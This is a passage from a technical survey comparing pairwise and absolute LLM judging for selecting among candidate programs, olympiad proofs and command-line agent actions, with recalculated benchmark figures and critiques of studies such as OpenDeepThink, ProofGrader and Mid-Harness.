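| Training on writing only, both models using V1-Infer | 3.6 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Training on writing only, one attempt each | 2.9 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

On LiveCodeBench v5, for example, V1-PairRL solved 53.9% of the problems and V1-PointRL solved 47.4%. V1-PairRL had the 2× budget of 32 comparisons, while V1-PointRL rated each of its 16 candidates once.

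The last two rows suggest that V1-PairRL mainly made the model a better programmer. Its lead over the model trained only to write code was about the same with one attempt as with 16 candidates and V1-Infer, so better judging seems to have added little. Better programming may also explain part of its lead over V1-PointRL. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL scored about six points higher than V1-PointRL with a single attempt, so the choice between pairwise and absolute selection explains little of the 7.3-point gap. Practice in comparing programs may help a model check its own code as it writes.

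Practice at judging worked best on the model's current programs. Singh and colleagues trained another version on pairs that the original model had written before training began. V1-PairRL beat that version by 4.2 to 6.1 points on the three benchmarks when V1-Infer selected the answers for both. As the model improves, its mistakes change, and a judge trained on old programs has less practice with the new mistakes.

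## OpenDeepThink: ranking programs by repeated comparison

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, May 2026) combines pairwise selection, as in V1-Infer, with repeated rewriting. The system ranks programs by judging them in pairs, keeps the top-ranked ones unchanged and rewrites most of the batch, using criticisms that the judge wrote while comparing. The same model writes, judges and rewrites the programs, and in the main experiment that model is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system needs no extra training and runs no tests.

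### From 20 programs to one

The system works as follows:

1. Sample 20 programs.
2. Pair each program with four random opponents, which takes 40 comparisons. In each one, the judge names the program more likely to pass a contest's hidden tests, or declares a tie. It also writes one sentence on the main strength or flaw of each program.
3. Turn the results into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model.
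4. Copy the top five programs into the next batch unchanged, and drop the bottom five.
5. Rewrite each of the top 15, including the five just copied. The prompt contains the problem, the program and the judge's comments on it, sorted into wins, ties and losses. The model may repair the program or start again with another approach. The five copies and 15 rewrites form a new batch of 20.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 twice.
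7. Compare each program in the last batch with ten opponents, which takes 100 comparisons. Fit the model again and return the top program.

The total is 20 + 3 × (40 + 15) + 100 = 285 calls, of which 220 are comparisons. Calls within a round can run in parallel, so the eight rounds for a problem take roughly 27 minutes at about 200 seconds per call.

If both programs look wrong, the prompt tells the judge to prefer the one that needs fewer changes. This preference is useful for deciding what to rewrite, but not for the final choice.

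### Adjusting for the strength of opponents

With only four opponents each, a program's record depends heavily on whom it happened to meet. The Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this by choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable, where program i beats program j with probability σ(s_i − s_j). Apart from a small penalty described below, the best fit makes each program's expected number of wins equal its actual number:

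Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = W_i.

The sum runs over the opponents that program i met, and W_i is its number of wins, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose program P wins two of its four matches against opponents that all have a score of 1. Then 4σ(s − 1) = 2, so P's score is 1. Program Q wins three of four, but against opponents with a score of −1. Then 4σ(s + 1) = 3, so Q's score is ln 3 − 1, or about 0.10. P ranks higher, although ranking by win rate would put Q first, 75% to 50%.

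A program that wins all four matches has no finite best score, because raising its score always makes its results slightly more probable. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of (0.01/2) Σ s_i² from the quantity the fit maximizes. With this penalty, a program that beats four opponents with scores of 0 gets a score of about 4.5. The penalty also makes the scores average zero. Without it, adding the same constant to every score would fit the results equally well.

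V1-Infer's win rate accounts for winning margins, which OpenDeepThink ignores, but it doesn't adjust for opponents' strength. Zhou and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks better than a plain win rate, but they didn't test one against the other.

### What selection and rewriting contribute

The main test used 192 programming problems, 73 from Codeforces contests held after August 2025 and 119 from a national olympiad training program with private tests. Zhou and colleagues classed a problem as easy if over 95% of its first 20 programs passed, hard if 35% or less did, and medium otherwise. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and its last column gives pass@20 for those first 20 programs.

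| Tier | Problems | One attempt | Selected from the first 20 | Final choice | Pass@20 of the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 53 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 75 | 76 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Hard | 64 | 11 | 23 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 192 | 61 | 72 | 83 | 83 |

On medium problems, selection from the first batch accounted for most of the gain, and the later rounds solved only about three more problems. On hard problems, the final choice was right 39 percentage points more often than a single attempt. Zhou and colleagues credit 25 of those points to rewriting, because the success rate of an average program rose from 11% in the first batch to 36% in the last. They credit the other 14 to selection from the last batch.

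This division probably understates how much selection contributes, because the system also selects programs before each rewrite. Suppose three of the 20 programs are right and all three rank in the top five. The next batch contains those three and their three rewrites, which will usually be right too. If they are, the success rate doubles from 15% to 30% without the model repairing any wrong program.

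The last column of the table shows that half of the hard problems already had a correct program in the first batch, so a perfect selector would have matched the final result without any rewriting. Rewriting may help partly by increasing the number of correct programs until an unreliable judge can find one.

Zhou and colleagues tested the critiques separately on 500 programs, 194 of them correct. When the model rewrote each program once without feedback, it repaired 48 wrong programs and broke four correct ones, a net gain of 44. With critiques from four comparisons, it repaired 74 and broke six, a net gain of 68. So about two-thirds of the benefit came from rewriting alone. Praise alone gave a net gain of 45, almost the same as no feedback. The critiques helped most on medium problems, where they raised the repair rate for wrong programs by about 26 percentage points, compared with about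 4 on hard problems.

The benefit of the denser final round is less clear. Accuracy on hard problems was 42% after the first rewrite, stayed at 42% after the second and reached 50% after the third. Zhou and colleagues attribute the last rise to comparing each program with ten opponents instead of four, but the programs had also gone through another rewrite.

A simulation on ten hard problems gives better support for using ten opponents. For each problem, the model judged all 780 pairs among 40 programs, and Zhou and colleagues then replayed random subsets of the results. With a budget of 120 model calls for writing and comparing programs, the best allocation was 20 programs with ten opponents each. The best number of programs grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6, so with four times the budget it would be about 2.3 times as large, and each program would also get more comparisons.

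### Recalculating the 86% against 59%

Zhou and colleagues' main evidence for pairwise judging is a test on 500 pairs of programs, each with one program that passed the contest's tests and one that failed. Pairwise judging scored 86.2% and absolute judging 59.2%. Singh and colleagues make a similar claim for V1.

The two percentages measure different tasks. The absolute judge had to classify each program as right or wrong, and a pair counted as a success only if both verdicts were correct. The pairwise judge only had to pick the better program, and every pair contained one right program and one wrong one. (The system's standard prompt doesn't mention this, and it allows a tie.) Random guessing would score 25% on the absolute task and 50% on the pairwise one.

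For best-of-N, the useful number is how often the absolute verdicts would lead to the right program. Zhou and colleagues don't report this, but it follows from their other results. The absolute judge correctly labelled 96.4% of the accepted programs, 62.2% of the rejected ones, and both programs in 59.2% of pairs. The following table is calculated from these figures.

| Verdict on the accepted program | Verdict on the rejected program | Share of pairs | Selection |
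|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 59.2% | right |
| Yes | Yes | 96.4 − 59.2 = 37.2% | tie |
| No | No | 62.2 − 59.2 = 3.0% | tie |
| No | Yes | 0.6% (the remainder) | wrong |

The absolute judge tied on 40.2% of the pairs. Breaking those ties at random would be right half the time, which would raise its accuracy from 59.2% to 79.3%, about 7 points below the pairwise judge's 86.2%. The gap could be somewhat larger, because Zhou and colleagues don't state how they counted the pairwise judge's own ties. If they counted them as failures, giving half credit for them would raise the 86.2%.

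The recalculation also shows that when the absolute verdicts differed, they favored the right program in 296 of 299 pairs, or 99%. Nearly all the failures to pick the right program came from accepting both.

The pairwise judge chose correctly in 431 pairs. At most 299 of these were pairs on which the absolute verdicts differed, so it was right on at least 132 of the 201 ties, or 66%. A developer could therefore use the absolute verdicts first and compare only the ties. This would be right on at least 85.6% of these pairs, about as often as comparing every pair, and possibly much more often. The absolute verdicts would also show whether the winner was judged correct. The selector in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* follows the same principle.

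*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) is an independent check that also uses pairs of one right and one wrong program. When its judges rated each program alone from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. The next table shows results, in percent, for four of the ten models tested both ways. The column that splits the ties evenly is again a recalculation.

| Judge | Absolute: right | Absolute: wrong | Absolute: tied | Absolute, ties split evenly | Pairwise |
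|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 67.1 |

Pairwise judging leads by 3 to 22 points across all ten models, with a median of about 9. Some of that lead may come from the pairwise prompt, which required the model to write its own solution before judging.

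Landesberg also gives ties half credit, and pairwise judging still leads by a wide margin on chat answers, with 80.6% against 60.5% for absolute scores. Pairwise judging keeps an advantage in all three tests when each method judges once, but on Zhou and colleagues' programs the advantage is about a quarter of the headline figure.

### Two selectors on the same programs

Absolute judging does better when each program is judged repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini judge each of the first 20 programs 14 times and returned the one with the most yes verdicts, breaking ties at random. On the hard tier, these 280 judgements selected a correct program for 26% of the problems, compared with 23% for the 40 comparisons in OpenDeepThink's first round.

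Pairwise judging was no more accurate here, but it came within about two problems out of 64 while using a seventh of the calls. Its 40 comparisons required reading 80 programs, while the absolute judge read 280. Both methods picked a correct program for far fewer than the 50% of problems that had one in the batch. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how accurate 280 comparisons of the same programs would be.

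Repetition helps because the judge may accept two programs at different rates even if it usually accepts both. Suppose it accepts a right program 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. With a single verdict on each, they tie in 58% of cases. With 14 verdicts on each, they tie in about 3%. Kwok and colleagues found a similar effect on command-line tasks, where ties fell from 26.7% to 5.5% when they averaged 16 whole-number scores instead of using a single score.

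Zhou and colleagues compare the 26% with OpenDeepThink's final 50%, but the 50% also includes the benefit of rewriting. They then ran a fairer test in which the absolute method also included rewriting. The model revised each of the 20 programs six times, seeing only that program and the problem, and then judged each result eight times. This took 300 calls and solved 41% of the hard problems.

Zhou and colleagues call the remaining nine-point gap "pure selection signal", but the two methods chose from different batches. On average, 33% of programs were correct after the separate revisions, compared with 36% in OpenDeepThink's last batch. Selection therefore added 8 points for the absolute judge and 14 for the pairwise judge, a difference of 6 points.

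Even that comparison may favor OpenDeepThink, because equal averages can hide differences in how correct programs are spread across problems. If one correct program ranks in the top five every time and its rewrites stay correct, the system turns it into two, then four, then eight. With separate revision, there is still only one correct program among the 20 unless the model repairs another. Either judge would find a correct program more easily when there are eight than when there is only one. To isolate the effect of selection, Zhou and colleagues would have to run both selectors on the same revised batch.

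The paper also reports that OpenDeepThink solved 32 hard problems, while the absolute method reliably solved only six. However, OpenDeepThink got credit if its single final choice was correct, whereas the absolute method got credit only if every program tied for first was correct. With ties broken at random, the absolute method would solve about 26.

The count of six is still informative because it means right and wrong programs tied for first place on at least 20 other problems. Eight verdicts per program did not separate them, but a few comparisons among the tied programs might have.

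### Unsolved problems and other subjects

Zhou and colleagues also ran the system with two models that were less accurate in one attempt than Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini 3 Flash on the medium tier, accuracy rose from 39% for one attempt to 76% for the final choice. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy tier, it rose from 28% to 60%.

In these two runs, 17 problems had no correct program in the first batch, and no later batch had more than one correct program in 20 for any of them. Selection alone could not have solved these problems, and rewriting barely helped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system amplifies partial competence rather than creating new abilities.

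Outside programming, the system slightly lowered the accuracy of the selected answer, from 58.5% to 54.3%. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, with 12 candidates per question and two rounds of rewriting. The table gives the results by subject, leaving out two subjects with one question each.

| Subject | Questions | First batch | Last batch | Approximate change in questions |
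|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34 | 56% | 61% | +2 |
| Biology and medicine | 7 | 43% | 57% | +1 |
| Physics | 6 | 33% | 50% | +1 |
| Computer science and AI | 15 | 67% | 64% | 0 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 8 | 75% | 50% | −2 |
| Other | 10 | 70% | 40% | −3 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that comparison helps where answers are objectively checkable and hurts where correctness is more a matter of judgment. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because each change amounts to at most three questions and computer science did not improve.

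The rewritten answers do not seem to have been worse, since the accuracy of a random candidate did not fall and majority voting improved by 3.1 points. The loss came from the final choice, even though each answer was now compared with ten others instead of four. If the loss is more than chance, the judge probably preferred certain wrong answers consistently, and more comparisons of the same kind would not fix that.

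Guan and Du found a similar weakness on 300 multiple-choice questions from the same exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote eight answers to each question, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them in a knockout tournament. When the judge was asked five times per match which solution was better, the winner was right on 43.3% of the questions, compared with 48.0% for majority voting. When each of the five judgements covered a separate aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, accuracy rose to 49.7%, which is 19 more questions than the general comparison got right but only five more than voting.

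## Olympiad proofs: comparison and absolute grading tested on the same tasks

Researchers could score most of the selectors described so far automatically, by matching final answers or running tests. Neither method works for a mathematical proof. The problem often states the result to prove, so every candidate ends with the same conclusion, and a selector can't take a vote or look for conflicting answers. Right and wrong proofs then differ only in their arguments, and a single false step can invalidate pages of correct work.

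A correct final answer is weak evidence of a valid proof. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had experts read contest solutions that ended in the correct answer. Only 59.5% of those by OpenAI's o3 contained a valid proof. Of more than 1,700 wrong proofs in the same study, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of these.

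Olympiad graders score each proof from 0 to 7 and give credit for partial progress. Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, whose divisors of a certain lower degree each have at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that some root isn't real. One marking scheme gives a point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three further steps. A proof with a flaw in its last step can still earn 5 points, and one that stops after the first of the three further steps can earn 3. A selector can therefore do well by finding either a complete proof or the best of several incomplete ones.

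### Tournaments ahead in the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), labelled the proofs correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it deserved at least 5 points out of 7. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 5% per judge.

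To compare selectors, Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems, and human judges labelled all 480. The same model then chose among the proofs in four ways. The absolute methods were a verdict of correct or incorrect and a score from 0 to 7. The pairwise methods were a knockout and a tournament in which every proof met every other, with a Bradley–Terry fit to rank them. (The paper calls the second tournament "Swiss", but it is a full round robin, unlike the Swiss pairing in V1-Infer.)

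| Selector | Calls for eight proofs | Problems with a correct proof selected |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 0 | 26% |
| Absolute verdicts or scores | 8 | about 36% |
| Knockout | 7 | about 44% |
| All pairs | 28 | 47% |

The knockout's result is more striking because it used one fewer call than the absolute methods, though each call included two proofs. The absolute methods also stopped improving after five candidates, while the tournaments kept improving. A ten-point lead is only six of the 60 problems, but all the selectors chose from the same proofs, so luck in writing the proofs can't explain the lead. On a larger set of 134 problems, the all-pairs tournament again came first and raised accuracy by 17 points over a single attempt.

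The absolute judge had the same disadvantage as in the programming tests. When it accepted several proofs, the selector picked one of them arbitrarily, and the experiment didn't use repeated judgments to break such ties.

### Grading ahead on ProofBench

A few months later, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They built ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that experts scored from 0 to 7, and used it to design an absolute judge called ProofGrader. ProofGrader gives o3 the proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from that solution. It runs o3 five times on each proof and takes the median score.

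A separate test used ProofGrader to select proofs for 29 problems from 2025 contests. For each problem, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts scored all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader selected averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Those selected by a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and a perfect selector would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader also beat both a knockout tournament and an all-pairs tournament at every number of candidates, although the all-pairs tournament still seemed to be improving at 16 candidates.

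To select among 16 proofs, an all-pairs tournament needs 120 comparisons, ProofGrader makes 80 calls, and a knockout needs only 15 comparisons. Ma and colleagues describe pairwise selection as needing much more computation than ProofGrader, which is true of the all-pairs tournament but not of the knockout.

ProofGrader's biggest advantage may be its answer key, which consists of a reference solution and a marking scheme. On the main ProofBench set, a single o3 run's scores differed from the experts' by 0.96 points on average with the key and 1.68 without it. Without the key, o3 scored weak proofs far too high. It gave one proof of a Putnam problem 7 points as essentially correct, while the same model with the key found a fatal flaw and gave it 1. Without the key, the absolute judge was also much worse at selecting among candidate proofs. Ma and colleagues don't state whether the judges in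 the tournaments had the key. A developer who wants a proof of an unsolved problem has no reference solution to give the judge.

The two studies also used different measures. Dekoninck and colleagues counted correct proofs, whereas Ma and colleagues averaged points. A selector can average more points than another while solving fewer problems. For example, a selector that returns perfect proofs on 12 of the 29 problems and 1-point proofs on the other 17 averages 3.48 points, while one that returns perfect proofs on only 10 problems and 3-point proofs on the other 19 averages 4.38.

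This matters a lot because only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth 6 points or more. A perfect selector would average 4.62 points per problem, or 134 in total, and those 14 problems would contribute between 84 and 98 of them. The remaining 27% to 37% of the points would come from picking the best wrong proof on the other 15 problems, where a judge limited to "correct" and "incorrect" can do little better than guess.

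ProofGrader may also have a slight advantage because the experts who scored its test set could consult an AI-written assessment of each proof. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges similar notes for most of the corpus but withheld them in the selection experiment to avoid biasing the result.

### Thirty-two judgements per proof

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by running both approaches on both selection sets. They used two newer open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and repeated every experiment with eight random seeds. The absolute judge read each proof 32 times, giving either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 7, and averaged the results. The comparison method was an all-pairs tournament that returned the proof with the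 most wins.

Whether comparison or absolute grading worked better depended on the model and the set of problems. Grading from 0 to 7 was no more reliable than yes-or-no verdicts for finding a correct proof, but the proofs selected with it had higher average scores. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that this kind of grading is better at finding the best incorrect proof, which would explain part of ProofGrader's large lead over the yes-or-no judge.

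They also found no benefit from giving either kind of judge a reference proof or marking scheme, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. This is hard to reconcile with the large benefit that Ma and colleagues found. The newer models may need these materials less, or the materials may help more with awarding partial credit than with finding a complete proof. The 29 problems are too few to tell, since each one changes the accuracy by 3.4 points.

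The two methods tied, but comparison looks better once the calls are counted. Judging each of eight proofs 32 times takes 256 calls, while the tournament takes 28 comparisons. For 16 proofs, absolute grading takes 512 calls and the tournament takes 120. Even if each comparison counts double because it covers two proofs, the tournament required only about a fifth to a half as much reading. Absolute grading probably needed fewer calls than it used, as its accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus problems levelled off after 20 to 30 judgements per proof. Still, the most likely explanation for the original conflict is that absolute verdicts are a good basis for selection only when many are averaged.

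Some judges are much better suited to one format than the other. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests them on proofs in a formal language and counts a comparison as correct only if the judge prefers the better proof in both orders. The model Gödel-Prover-SFT scored 36.4% when it judged proofs alone but 0.8% when it compared them. Random guessing would score 25% on the comparisons, so the model must nearly always have chosen by position. RISE-Judge, a model trained for judging, scored 18.9% on single proofs and 32.0% on pairs. A developer therefore can't assume that the best absolute judge on a leaderboard will also be the best at comparing.

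### A knockout followed by grading

Neither method is practical for hundreds of proofs. With 256 candidates, 32 judgements each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640. A knockout needs only 255 comparisons, but a correct proof has to win eight matches in a row. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore use a knockout to cut the field and absolute judging to make the final choice:

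1. Generate 256 proofs.
2. Run four rounds of a pairwise knockout, which leave 128, 64, 32 and then 16 proofs. This takes 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 = 240 comparisons.
3. Judge each of the 16 finalists alone 32 times, which takes 512 calls.
4. Return the finalist with the highest average.

The whole selection takes 752 calls, less than a tenth as many as absolute judging alone. It also has fewer sequential steps than a complete knockout, because all 512 judgements can run at once after the fourth round.

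Stopping the knockout early protects a rare correct proof. Suppose only one of the 256 proofs is correct and it beats a wrong proof 90% of the time. It has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving four rounds, but only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of surviving all eight. Once it reaches the last 16, no single bad comparison can eliminate it, and the 32 judgements average out much of the judge's inconsistency.

The order of the stages suits what each method does well. Most of the 240 comparisons only need to discard weak proofs, and the occasional mistakes of a method that uses little compute do the least harm there. The final judgements give each finalist a score that doesn't depend on the other proofs, so a developer could refuse to return a winner with a low score, though the published method always returns a proof. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* reverses the order, using absolute verdicts to find the finalists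 and comparisons to choose among them. That takes more compute when there are many candidates, because every one needs repeated verdicts.

Most of the evidence for the combined method comes from problems with final answers, which are quicker to score. With GPT-OSS-120B, the method solved every AIME 2025 problem in all eight runs. It also clearly beat majority voting on final-answer problems and did at least as well as a GenSelect knockout alone.

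The evidence for proofs comes from one problem. Mahdavi and colleagues chose problem 2 of USAMO 2025 because GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve it. The combined method, with the numbers above, returned a correct proof half the time, while their baseline without the extra sampling and judging never did. The result is encouraging, but much of the gain could come from generating 256 proofs. Testing the selection method itself would require giving other selectors the same 256 proofs.

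### The prompt as a hidden threshold

An absolute judge needs a standard for how complete a proof must be, and much of that standard comes from the prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues tested three prompts on 204 proofs from 2025 olympiads, taking the majority of five verdicts each time. One was a general request to check a solution step by step, and another came from the Open Proof Corpus. The third, taken from an agent built to solve olympiad problems, required the judge to look for errors without repairing them and to accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified.

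The table gives two percentages for each judge. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts.

| Prompt | Qwen3-30B precision | Qwen3-30B recall | GPT-OSS-120B precision | GPT-OSS-120B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General check | 18 | 100 | 42 | 95 |
| Open Proof Corpus | 23 | 100 | 46 | 99 |
| Strict olympiad grader | 58 | 87 | 94 | 45 |

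With the strict prompt, nearly every proof that GPT-OSS-120B accepted was correct, but it rejected more than half of the correct ones. With either of the other two prompts, it accepted nearly all the correct proofs but an even larger number of wrong ones. The model and the proofs were the same each time, so a verdict of "correct" means little unless one also knows the prompt. The choice of prompt affects best-of-N selection less than it affects a fixed threshold, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

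Training can make the prompt matter less. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on the human labels from the Open Proof Corpus. Afterwards, the Open Proof Corpus prompt and the strict prompt gave similar results, and precision with the Open Proof Corpus prompt rose from 23% to 54%.

Much of this improvement seems to come from greater strictness. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the judge on solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Precision barely changed, from 60% to 63%, while recall, the share of right solutions the judge accepted, fell from 67% to 17%. Because the set was balanced, it follows that the judge accepted about 44% of wrong solutions before training and 10% afterwards. It accepted far fewer solutions of both kinds but was hardly any better at telling right from wrong. The researchers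 suspect that the judge learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications, more than false mathematics.

### Scores that a rule about hyphens can earn

The Open Proof Corpus also tests absolute judges on 292 proofs. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% by majority vote over five verdicts. Two human judges agree 90.4% of the time, so Dekoninck and colleagues describe the best models as human-level judges.

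Mahdavi and colleagues showed that a judge can get much of such a score without following the proofs. They wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains a line of three hyphens and the problem does not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. A small classifier, given only a numerical summary of each problem and proof, was right 75% of the time and beat Claude Sonnet 4. The rule works because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than most, tended to separate sections with hyphens.

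Accuracy of 90% on a mixed collection may therefore not carry over to choosing among 16 proofs of one problem by one model, because the shared problem and nearly uniform style remove both clues. GPT-5 did not necessarily use the same shortcuts, however.

ProofGrader had related weaknesses, even with a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues studied 50 proofs on which its scores were far from the experts'. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery, even when the central claim was false. One proof depended on a function never being negative, although simple counterexamples showed that it could be. ProofGrader tended to treat such errors as missing explanations. It also sometimes took points off a valid proof because the model had first tried another approach and abandoned it.

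Seeing a second proof might help the judge catch some of these errors, but if the judge favors polished writing, it can overrate a polished proof as easily in a comparison as when grading it alone.

### Seven wrong proofs accepted by GPT-5

Mahdavi and colleagues hoped to use GPT-5 to grade the results of their own experiments. They collected 24 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B for each of the two hardest problems they tried, problems 5 and 6 of USAMO 2025. All 48 proofs contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, a false acceptance rate of 14.6%. It rejected the other 41, so its accuracy was 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this.

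One of the accepted proofs shows how a judge can miss an error that invalidates everything. Problem 5 asks for which positive integers k the expression

(1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ C(n, i)ᵏ

is an integer for every positive integer n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is all even k. The proof reaches this answer, and its argument that odd k fail is sound.

For even k, the proof counts tables of 0s and 1s with n rows and k columns, where every column has the same number of 1s. There are exactly Σᵢ C(n, i)ᵏ such tables. The proof then places the n rows around a circle with n + 1 positions and puts a marker in the position left over. Turning the circle produces n + 1 different arrangements, so the number of arrangements is a multiple of n + 1. All of this is correct. The next step is the claim that arrangements and tables match one to one, which would make the number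 of tables a multiple of n + 1 too.

The arrangements and tables don't match one to one. Turning the circle moves the marker and the rows together, so reading the rows from the marker onwards gives the same table in all n + 1 positions. Each table therefore has n + 1 arrangements. This makes the number of arrangements a multiple of n + 1 however many tables there are, so the argument proves nothing.

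The mistake is visible when k = 1 and n = 2. The argument never uses the fact that k is even, so it should also work for k = 1. But this case has four tables and 12 arrangements, and 12 is a multiple of 3 while 4 is not. The second half of the proof would therefore establish a result that the first half correctly disproves. GPT-5 still praised the construction and wrote that "the bijection and counting are clear, and the conclusion matches the ground truth".

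Every candidate proof for these two problems was wrong, so pairwise judging could not have selected a correct one, but GPT-5's 41 rejections would have been useful to a system that could abstain. A later section works out how the base rate of correct proofs, which is low here, affects how far an acceptance can be trusted.

### Later work on grading proofs

Proof grading remained difficult for language models in a test published in October 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions from 0 to 7, and their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most and equals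 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

Ospanov and colleagues also propose an absolute grader in which the eight possible grades for a single proof compete with one another. A model writes a defence of each grade, then rates how fair that defence is on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers first considered comparing the grades in pairs, but this used too many tokens on grades that were clearly wrong.

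They instead treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. After rating every grade once, the system always turns next to the grade g with the highest value of

μ_g + c √(2 ln t / N_g),

where μ_g is the grade's average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, N_g is the number of ratings it has had, t is the current round, and c is 0.25 in the main tests. The second term favours grades that have had few ratings. Suppose that by round 10 a grade of 5 has received ratings of 5 and 4, for an average of 0.875, while a grade of 3 has received a single 4, or 0.75. Their totals are 1.25 and 1.29, so the system looks at the grade of 3 again before settling on the 5.

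With 16 rounds, this method improved agreement with the experts by 26.4% and reduced grading error by 14% compared with ProofGrader. Both results measure grading accuracy, which can improve without the grader getting better at selecting proofs.

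## Agent actions: three judging formats and their cost

A proof or a program is finished before anyone judges it. An agent working at a computer's command line has to choose its next command many times in one task, and a bad choice can change the files or software that later commands depend on. A judge that reads completed runs can pick the best one but can't prevent the mistakes inside it. In September 2026, Kang and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST introduced Mid-Harness, which judges commands before they run. At each step:

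1. The agent's model samples eight candidate commands from the same history.
2. A judge reads the task, the history and the candidates, but not the reasoning that led to each candidate.
3. The harness, the program that connects the model to the computer, executes the command that the judge picks.
4. Mid-Harness discards the other seven commands, and the model samples eight new ones after reading the output.

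The judge can't run any of the commands to see what happens, so it has to predict their effects.

### Three formats with one small judge

The main tests used TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for command-line work, on 98 tasks from the benchmark TerminalBench-Lite. The group-wise judge picks one command from the group, and the absolute judge scores each command from 0 to 10. The pairwise judge rates two commands from 1 to 10 and picks a winner. Mid-Harness then ranks the commands by the same margin-weighted win rate that V1-Infer uses.

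The pairs come from a tournament that Kwok and colleagues designed, which arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbors. Each candidate is first in one pair and second in the other, which offsets any preference for either position. The four with the best results are then compared with all the others. With eight candidates, this skips only the pairs among the bottom four that were not neighbors, so it takes 22 to 25 comparisons, hardly fewer than the 28 for every pair. The reduction is much larger for big batches. With 64 candidates and a top four, the tournament needs at most 310 comparisons instead of 2,016.

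The table shows pass@1 in percent, averaged over three runs per task. The agent scored 50.0% when it executed a single sampled command at each step.

| Judge | Format | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B | group-wise | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| TMAX-9B | absolute | 52.7 | 52.4 |
| TMAX-9B | pairwise | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements | pairwise | 55.4 | 57.1 |
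| GPT-5.6 Sol | group-wise | 64.6 | 68.0 |

Sampling eight commands and executing the first valid one scored 49.7%, so extra candidates were useless without a judge.

Pairwise judging did best among the three self-judging formats, but with eight candidates it beat absolute judging by only seven successful runs out of 294. Its gain over the agent with no judge was larger, at 4.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.7 to 10.2) includes zero. The formats finished in the same order with four candidates, which is mild evidence that the order is real.

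These comparisons are also noisier than most in earlier sections, where the selectors chose from the same answers. Once two judges pick different commands, the agent faces different situations and samples different candidates from then on. Kang and colleagues had no labels for which commands were right, so they could measure a judge only by whether whole runs succeeded.

### A better judge

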